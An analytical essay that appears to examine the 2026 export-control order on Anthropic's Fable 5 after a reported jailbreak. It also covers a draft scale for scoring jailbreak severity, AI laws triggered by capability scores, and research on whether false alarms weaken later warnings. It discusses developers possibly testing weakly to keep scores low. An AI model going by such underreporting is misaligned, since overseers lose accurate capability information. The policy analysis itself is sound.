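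The order lasted 18 days, while none of the precautions that developers adopted themselves in 2025 and 2026 has a recorded end. A named official could lift the order, and customers, members of Congress and the company had strong reasons to press him to do so. The settlement did not resolve whether the alarm had been false. Lutnick did not say that it had been, and ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes him as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, a commercial release.

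Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress, however, that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that path. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the White House sped up work on a more systematic way to approve models. By then OpenAI had limited its own release of GPT-5.6, and it told Axios that the government reviews it had gone through were not sustainable. The alarm thus also burdened OpenAI, although it had been about another company.

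### Scoring a bypass by what it unlocks

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of any agreed way to say how serious a bypass is. In July it published a draft scale, on which it had worked with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic calls it the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, and it runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a bypass on four questions and add up the results:

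- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools that already exist?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

If the answer to the first question is that the bypass adds no capability, scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A bypass that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any tool could, would have been serious. The same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

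If Anthropic is right about the eight models, Amazon's bypass would also score zero or close to it. Anthropic drafted the scale just after an argument that the scale would have settled in its favour. Measuring the gain is still the right principle, since it applies the uplift idea from biology to bypasses. But it has the same weakness as any comparison with what already exists. If several companies release equally dangerous models, a bypass of any one of them scores zero.

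The draft also deliberately biases levels upward, because assessors may raise the calculated level but never lower it. Suppose the calculation is one level too high for half of all bypasses and one level too low for the other half. If assessors correct only the low ones, the final levels will be half a level too high on average. If a company or government also sets a cautious level at which to act, it adds a second margin of caution to the one already in the levels.

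CNAS proposes similar questions but would have CAISI and the NSA answer them. They would reproduce each reported bypass and try it on other companies' models before judging how serious it is. This is the better arrangement because in June the only published comparison with other models came from Anthropic, whose product was off the market.

### Which laws a capability score can trigger

The June order used export-control powers and had no published trigger. Laws written for AI do have triggers, most of which depend on size, measured by computing power or revenue. A developer can look up both figures, so an inflated test score cannot set off these size-based triggers.

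| Law | Trigger based on size | Trigger based on capability |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training creates a presumption | "High-impact capabilities", or designation by the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Only the thresholds in the developer's own framework |
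| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Closely follows California | Only the thresholds in the developer's own framework |

Only the EU AI Act lets a capability finding bring a model under stricter rules. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Evaluators may establish this with benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk under Article 52, using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include benchmark results, the number of parameters, the training data, computing power, the kinds of input and output, and the numbers of business and individual users.

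An inflated score could therefore contribute to a false designation, but seldom for the largest models, which pass the computing threshold anyway. The risk falls mainly on developers of smaller, efficient models whose scores overstate their abilities. Designation would place a real but limited burden on them. The developer of a designated model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft, but doesn't have to stop selling it.

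A scientific panel of independent experts that advises the Commission can also start the process. Under Article 90, it may send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 or poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons. It imposes no duty on the developer by itself, but the Commission may respond by demanding documents or running its own tests, and in serious cases it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The alert works like the screen described earlier and the Commission's inquiry like the confirming test, so a false alert leads to an investigation rather than the loss of a product.

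### How a voluntary threshold becomes a legal one

California's law requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that explains how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law sets no capability threshold of its own. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. So if a company's framework says it will activate certain safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, an inconclusive test now creates a legal duty to activate them.

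The law can make a false alarm harder to avoid. A company that suspects its test overstates a model's capabilities cannot quietly waive the safeguards if its framework ties them to the score. It can rewrite the framework, but must publish the change and its justification within 30 days. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A company that promises to act when a test score reaches 40 can easily break that promise, so it runs much more legal risk than one that says it "may consider" further measures at severe levels of risk. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded are already closer to the vaguer kind.

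California's definition of catastrophic risk also bears on the argument about Fable 5. It excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the general-purpose kind of AI that all these companies make. A developer could excuse an answer by pointing to a textbook, but not to a rival's chatbot. This closes the gap in the severity scale, but it also counts some dangers that a company cannot prevent by acting alone.

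The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar effect. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. They must define levels of risk by what models can do, and add a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for under-elicitation, improvements after testing, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. Putting the precaution in the margin is sensible because it leaves the test score unchanged. Since past accuracy counts, a developer with a documented record of overestimates can also argue for a smaller margin.

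### Contesting a designation

The EU has the clearest procedure for a developer that thinks the alarm is false. A company whose model exceeds the computing threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue at the same time that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument. If the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new, objective and detailed reasons. By then the model might be obsolete. Anthropic, for example, replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 84 days.

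In California, a company would have no designation to contest and would defend itself if the attorney general sued. The law protects statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest report of a test result that turned out to be wrong should not count as a misleading claim.

Developers have the least recourse against export-control orders, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from most of the court review that applies to other federal agencies. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order to Anthropic was nevertheless on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed the powers for AI systems that the public uses over the internet. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated, so no court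 has ruled on these arguments.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked for the kind of information a company would need to challenge the order. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) asks Lutnick for the factual basis of the military intelligence risk and the criteria for lifting the order. It also asks whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. Anthropic's position is that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. A rule requiring officials to answer the four members' questions before an order took effect, or within days in an emergency, would provide much of that process.

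### Whether legal duties encourage low scores

A developer can avoid a capability trigger, but not a size trigger, by testing badly. It can do this without fraud by giving the model fewer attempts or weaker tools, or by stopping once the results look reassuring. California forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers, but a company that runs a weak test and describes it accurately breaks neither rule.

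The events of June gave developers another reason to be cautious about what they publish. Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Sacks used this against the company, arguing that it could not call a bypass minor after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. Rival developers might conclude that it is safer to describe their models' cyber abilities modestly. Companies may also think harder before letting partners test their models, since Amazon's researchers had reported the bypass to Anthropic in the ordinary way.

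There is no public evidence that any developer has lowered a score for these reasons, and one prominent case suggests the opposite. Two months after the Fable 5 order ended, OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached its highest cyber level. It had also told the White House about the model's delay without being asked, which suggests that a company may see disclosure as protection against a sudden order. But Astra's abilities were hard to hide, since outside experts had tested it and attackers would eventually have shown what it could do. The temptation to lower a score is stronger in biology, where results are ambiguous and a low score is hard to disprove.

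A developer's incentive to test hard depends on what happens after it reports a high score. If the score first leads to a closer look by independent testers, an honest developer loses little by testing hard, and a false alarm ends when the results of the second test come back. An immediate 90-minute deadline would instead give every developer a reason to prefer a weaker test.

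## Studies of warnings: do false alarms weaken later ones?

If a false alarm makes people less willing to act on the next warning, it keeps doing harm after the developer lifts the safeguards. Researchers call this drop in willingness the cry-wolf effect. They have studied it mostly in weather warnings, especially American tornado warnings, because about three in four of those prove false and the government keeps records of them. It is reasonable to trust a source somewhat less when it is often wrong, so it helps to work out how much less before asking how people behave.

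### How a reasonable listener responds

Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous and that a company's alarm sounds for 90% of the dangerous ones. What the alarm tells a listener depends on how often it also sounds for safe models. If it sounds for 20% of them, 1,000 new models will set off 45 true alarms and 190 false ones on average, so an alarm means a 19% chance of danger. If it sounds for only 2% of safe models, there will be 19 false alarms, and an alarm means a 70% chance. In general, if *f* is the share of safe models that set off the alarm,

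$$P(\text{danger, given an alarm}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 f}$$

A listener who doesn't know *f* can estimate it from the alarm's record. Suppose the listener initially thinks *f* is equally likely to be 20% or 2%. When the first alarm sounds, the chance of danger is 30%. If that alarm proves false, the odds that *f* is 20% rather than 2% rise from even to 10 to 1, because an alarm with the higher rate goes off falsely ten times as often. When the next alarm sounds, the chance of danger is just over 20%.

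However many false alarms follow, this discounting cannot lower the estimate below 19%, the figure for the worst alarm the listener thought possible. If the listener comes to suspect that the alarm sounds at random, the estimate can fall further, but only to 5%, the chance of danger before the alarm. Someone with a break-even probability of 1% should take precautions at any of these figures. False alarms can justify ignoring a warning only if the listener's break-even probability is higher than the remaining estimate.

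### Studies of real warnings

Weather researchers usually report the false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings not followed by an event, whereas *f* is a share of safe cases. The careless alarm above has a false alarm ratio of 81%, and the careful one has a ratio of 30%. The ratio for American tornado warnings was 74% over five years, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015).

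One review of earlier research found that most studies of hurricanes, tornadoes and floods showed no cry-wolf effect. The best-known hurricane study, by Dow and Cutter (1998), examined how coastal residents responded to repeated evacuation orders. It found that false alarms did not significantly change people's decisions about whether to leave. Residents seemed to rely more on their own judgement of their situation than on the official record.

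The economists Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties from 1986 onwards across parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher ratios, even after the analysis allowed for the tornadoes' strength and frequency and how much notice people had. Trainor and colleagues report that an earlier analysis by the same pair found 29% to 40% more casualties where the ratio is high, but do not say how high. This evidence is valuable because warnings are meant to reduce casualties. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone took shelter, and places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also differ in ways that the comparison missed.

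Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues phoned 804 people in 17 places, within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning there, and asked what they had done. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio had taken less protective action. The team estimated that when the ratio was 10 points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing were about 39% lower. They believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence of such a link, and urged significant caution in interpreting it.

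Four years later, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that a county's false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people online in twelve southeastern states, and the average respondent's county had a ratio of about 87%. In the first two of their four surveys, a ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with anything from a 3% fall to a 15% rise in the odds of acting. That range excludes the 18% fall in the earlier study, so small samples alone do not explain the disagreement.

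### Why the studies disagree

Everyone in a county shares the same false alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews contain at most 17 different values of it. The places ranged from rural Oklahoma to the Bronx and differ in much besides their warnings. Lim and colleagues compared people within the same state, which removes some of those differences, and had respondents from many more counties, so their estimate seems less vulnerable to these problems.

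In Lim and colleagues' study, however, the average respondent's county had received only about 12.6 warnings in five years, so one more tornado would have changed the county's false alarm ratio by 8 percentage points. That much chance variation would make a real but weak effect hard to detect. The study also relied on what people remembered and chose to report, perhaps long after the event, whereas Trainor and colleagues asked about a particular day in the past few weeks.

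In both studies, people had little idea of the true false alarm ratio. Nearly 65% of the people Trainor's team interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. Lim's respondents put the ratio at 39% on average, less than half the real figure, and about 30% of them lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false. It is unclear how people could respond to a ratio they do not perceive. Repeated false alarms might dull their reactions without their noticing, or the ratio might be correlated with something else about the county that affects how people respond.

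Results for the perceived ratio are no clearer. It made no difference in Trainor's interviews. Jauernic and van den Broeke found in 2017 that Nebraska undergraduates who perceived more false alarms were less likely to shelter. In Lim's surveys, people who perceived more were slightly more likely to report acting. People who follow warnings closely may both notice the false ones and take shelter, which would produce Lim's result even if false alarms made everyone slightly less likely to act.

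Lim and colleagues conclude that worries about a complacent public "may be overblown", and some of the answers they collected support this. After a false alarm, 57.9% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, and people mostly felt relieved and grateful. But 55% would look for more information before deciding whether to act, which takes time they may not have in a tornado. Asked why they had not acted on a past warning, 21.3% said an earlier experience had told them they were not in danger. Together, the studies are consistent with false alarms having a small effect that other influences, such as having children or a family emergency plan, can easily outweigh.

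### Warnings that state a probability

An ordinary tornado warning tells people that a tornado is present or imminent but gives no probability, so the field studies could not show whether people would tolerate false alarms better if they knew the odds. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this in a laboratory in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*.

PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) describes an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which 354 psychology students played the manager of a road maintenance company, deciding each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile on average when the chance of a freeze was above 20%. Some students had a computer adviser that recommended salting whenever the probability passed a set level.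 LeClerc and Joslyn varied that level, which changed the share of recommendations that proved false.

When the adviser used the correct threshold of 20%, 64% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms. When it used 10%, the share was 68%, and students trusted it less, followed it less and lost more money. LeClerc and Joslyn called this the first evidence of a significant cry-wolf effect on weather decisions from a controlled experiment, though the effect was only moderate. Part of the effect may have been good judgment, because spending $1,000 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $5,000 is bad advice, and students were right to ignore some of it.

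Raising the level above 20% did not help much. At 30%, with 60% false alarms, compliance and decisions were about the same as at 20%. At 40%, the adviser rarely warned and students trusted it more than the one set at 10%, but their choices agreed with it no more often than those of students who had no adviser.

Telling students the probability of a freeze helped more. With the adviser set correctly, it cut their expected cost from about $1,050 a night to $991, closing nearly half the gap to the $920 expected for someone who followed the rule perfectly. Without the probability, raising the level to 30% saved only about $16. In a related experiment with the same game, explaining to students why the advice would pay off in the long run made no difference to their trust or their decisions.

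Research on volcanoes supports the same idea. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that compliance falls most when people see alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. It suggests presenting alerts as signs of elevated risk, as fire-danger ratings do. But the experimental evidence comes from students playing for small prizes in a game where the roads froze on about a third of nights, so it doesn't show how people respond to a stated 1% chance of a catastrophe.

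### What the effect would add to the cost of a false alarm

The tornado estimates give a rough idea of how much one more false alarm matters. In a county where 9 of the last 12 warnings were false and half the people act on a warning, a tenth false alarm raises the false-alarm ratio from 75% to 77%. By Trainor's estimate, the share who act on the next warning then drops from 50% to about 49%.

Suppose the same happened with capability thresholds, where a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 99. Losing one percentage point of response to the next real warning would add about 1 unit of harm, which would raise the break-even probability of danger from 1% to about 2%. On Lim's estimates it would stay at 1%. If each false alarm reduced response by ten points, it would rise to about 10%. The loss could be larger if people remained sceptical through several real warnings, but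 a developer that puts the chance of danger at 20% would still activate its safeguards.

Missed dangers damage trust as well. Ripberger and colleagues found in 2015 that false alarms and missed tornadoes both lowered trust in the US National Weather Service, which made people less willing to respond to future warnings. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* compares false alarms and missed events for volcanoes. Authorities evacuated the area around La Soufrière in the Caribbean in 1976, and although no eruption followed, later reviewers judged the evacuation justified. The failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand brought lasting criticism. An organization that raises its threshold for warning to protect its credibility may therefore lose credibility by missing real dangers.

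The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters now use a higher threshold for issuing warnings, so they send out fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. Simmons sees merit in this, but Lim and colleagues recommend issuing the warning in doubtful cases. Neither side has shown how many lives the higher threshold has saved or lost.

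### What carries over to AI thresholds

Nobody seems to have published a survey or an experiment on whether false alarms about AI models make people less willing to heed later warnings. The weather studies are the closest evidence, and they apply to some audiences better than others.

The findings on false alarms apply best to staff inside AI companies. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* summarises research on people who work with alarm systems. Designers of safety equipment usually set alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity, so most alarms are false, and operators come to trust them less, react more slowly and sometimes stop responding. Staff who review what a safety classifier flags are in much the same position, since nearly all of it is harmless.

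For the public and for officials, the comparison with tornado warnings fails mainly because people find out within the hour whether a tornado came, while four of the five precautionary activations of 2025 and 2026 remain unresolved. Most people will notice only that nothing terrible happened, which is weak evidence that a model was safe if safeguards were on. Suppose a dangerous model without safeguards would cause visible harm within a year in 20% of cases, and safeguards prevent 90% of that harm. Someone who thought a model had a 20% chance of being dangerous should lower that estimate only to 19.7% after a quiet year. People tend to lower it much more. Programmers spent years repairing software that stored years as two digits, most of the failures they feared in January 2000 did not occur, and many people now remember Y2K as a panic.

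Listeners also have more reason to suspect an AI company than a weather service, because announcing that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it. When Trainor's interviewers asked what a false alarm was, 41.1% of people described an understandable error, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35.2% described a warning issued without good cause, and a few spoke of lies. People who trusted their local forecasters less saw more false alarms. The share who describe false alarms as warnings without good cause would probably be larger for AI.

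Responding to an AI warning is also more disruptive than responding to a tornado warning. Sheltering from a tornado takes minutes, and people are relieved if the alarm is false. A government that acts on an AI warning may delay a product for weeks, and a company may lose its place in the market. Governments and companies will therefore need stronger evidence before they act, however reliable they think the warner has been.

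### Warnings between rival companies

Companies have another reason to doubt a warning from a competitor, because it might be a tactic. The 2026 paper *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* analyses this mathematically, using two competing AI companies that each have a private early warning system. Each company decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to the other.

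In one result, each company fears losing its position and sets the level of risk at which it would act too high to be useful, so even a compelling warning fails to bring about joint action. The paper calls this hysteresis, a term for systems that stay in an old state after conditions have changed. The other result is that a company can undermine trust in shared evidence generally if it discloses evidence selectively to make a danger look more severe. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

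These results follow from assumptions about how rivals behave, and the paper does not show that real companies behave that way. But the reasoning fits the listener's calculation. When the company that sounds the careful alarm is honest, the alarm means a 70% chance of danger. If a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the company would announce a danger whatever its tests showed, the same alarm means only a 13% chance. If the rival can then run a check that exposes nine in ten invented warnings and passes every honest one, a warning that survives the check means a 53% chance, which recovers most of the drop.

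This is a reason not to let test scores err on the high side, because rivals who know that a company inflates its scores will discount its warnings when it needs them to act. Anthropic already had too little clear evidence to persuade other developers, and exaggerating it would have made them even harder to persuade.

How easily a rival can check a company's claim depends on the type of danger. Google could confirm OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra had found unreported flaws in Chrome, but companies withhold the details about biological dangers that a sceptical rival would most want to see.

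### The charge that AI warnings cry wolf

Critics of AI safety usually cite GPT-2 as their first example of a false alarm. OpenAI announced this text-writing model in February 2019 but published only a small version, saying it worried about malicious uses such as fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Far stronger models have since become freely available, and many people see the episode as needless alarm.

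In late 2024 the journalist Kevin Roose told a panel of technologists that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", since "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". A sceptic could make the same argument in 2026, when Anthropic declared Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release.

The warnings about GPT-2 and Mythos Preview are less alike than they may seem. In 2019, OpenAI had no capability threshold and no test that GPT-2 had failed, and it described its concern as a possibility that it wanted time to study. Mythos Preview had completed the British AI Security Institute's whole simulated network attack. The warnings also came from different companies, although several of Anthropic's founders were at OpenAI in 2019, so a listener may reasonably connect them. The GPT-2 case is a good reason to ask for evidence about Mythos, but it is little help in judging that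 evidence.

Defenders of the warnings reply that few specific predictions have failed. Around the time of Roose's remark, someone publicly asked on Twitter for predictions of AI catastrophe that had already proved false, and received none specific enough to count. The request reached mostly sympathetic readers, so this is weak evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who is often accused of alarmism, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might be 5 to 20 years away, and nobody can judge that estimate until 2043.

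The replies to the request did include proposals that look too strict in hindsight. The Future Society, a non-profit, suggested in 2023 that models trained with as few as 10<sup>23</sup> operations should face outside audits, and that developers should withdraw any they could not show to be trustworthy. Meta had already released a model above that line for anyone to download. Proposing a precaution is not the same as predicting harm, just as buying fire insurance is not the same as forecasting a fire. But people who hear a demand for drastic measures will infer a high probability of danger unless the speaker gives a lower one, so warners need to state this distinction to be protected by it.

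Another reply is that past false alarms do not show that the danger is absent. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, makes this argument in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Astral Codex Ten), using the example of a patient who takes rising doses of an untested drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may be unsafe, then says the same of 250 mg and 500 mg, and is wrong each time. The patient stops listening, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Each warning was reasonable because some dose had to be toxic and nobody knew which. Alexander thinks AI is similar. Each new model is like a higher dose, and he would be surprised if models never became able to help with serious attacks.

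His conclusion still allows a warner to lose credibility. How much a listener should discount the warner depends on the probability the warner gave. Suppose a listener is evenly split between a warner, who says each new model has a certain chance of causing a disaster, and a sceptic, who says the chance is zero. The table shows how much confidence the listener should keep in the warner if no disaster happens.

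| Chance the warner gave for each model | Confidence in the warner after 3 quiet releases | After 10 quiet releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 5% | 46% | 37% |
| 20% | 34% | 10% |
| 90% | 0.1% | Almost none |

After three releases without a disaster, a warner who put the risk at 2% loses almost no credibility, as Astral Codex Ten also calculates for a similar case, while one who put it at 90% loses nearly all of it. The calculation assumes that any disaster would have been visible and that no safeguards prevented it. Astral Codex Ten also restricts its argument to dangers that grow. If someone warns before every election that the winner will abolish democracy, each warning is no more likely to be true than the last, and the listener should eventually return to whatever estimate made sense before the warnings began.

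A parable popular among people who worry about AI retells Aesop's fable with probabilities. The boy cries, "there's a 5% chance there's a wolf!" The villagers come, find nothing and decide he is an alarmist. By his third warning nobody comes, and the wolf eats the villagers. The moral, like Grace's, is that most good warnings prove false.

The villagers who ignored the boy who cried wolf may have judged the odds correctly. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance of a wolf. If a wolf would be 100 times as bad for the boy as a false alarm, he should call out. If it would be only 10 times as bad for his neighbours as a wasted trip, they should come only when the chance is above 10%, so they are right to stay in bed. Repeating the warning more loudly will not change that, and claiming a 20% chance will work only until they notice the exaggeration. The boy can still get help by asking for less,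 such as one neighbour to look at the edge of the field. Similarly, a company with weak evidence that a model is dangerous can ask its rivals to rerun a test, which costs them far less than a pause.
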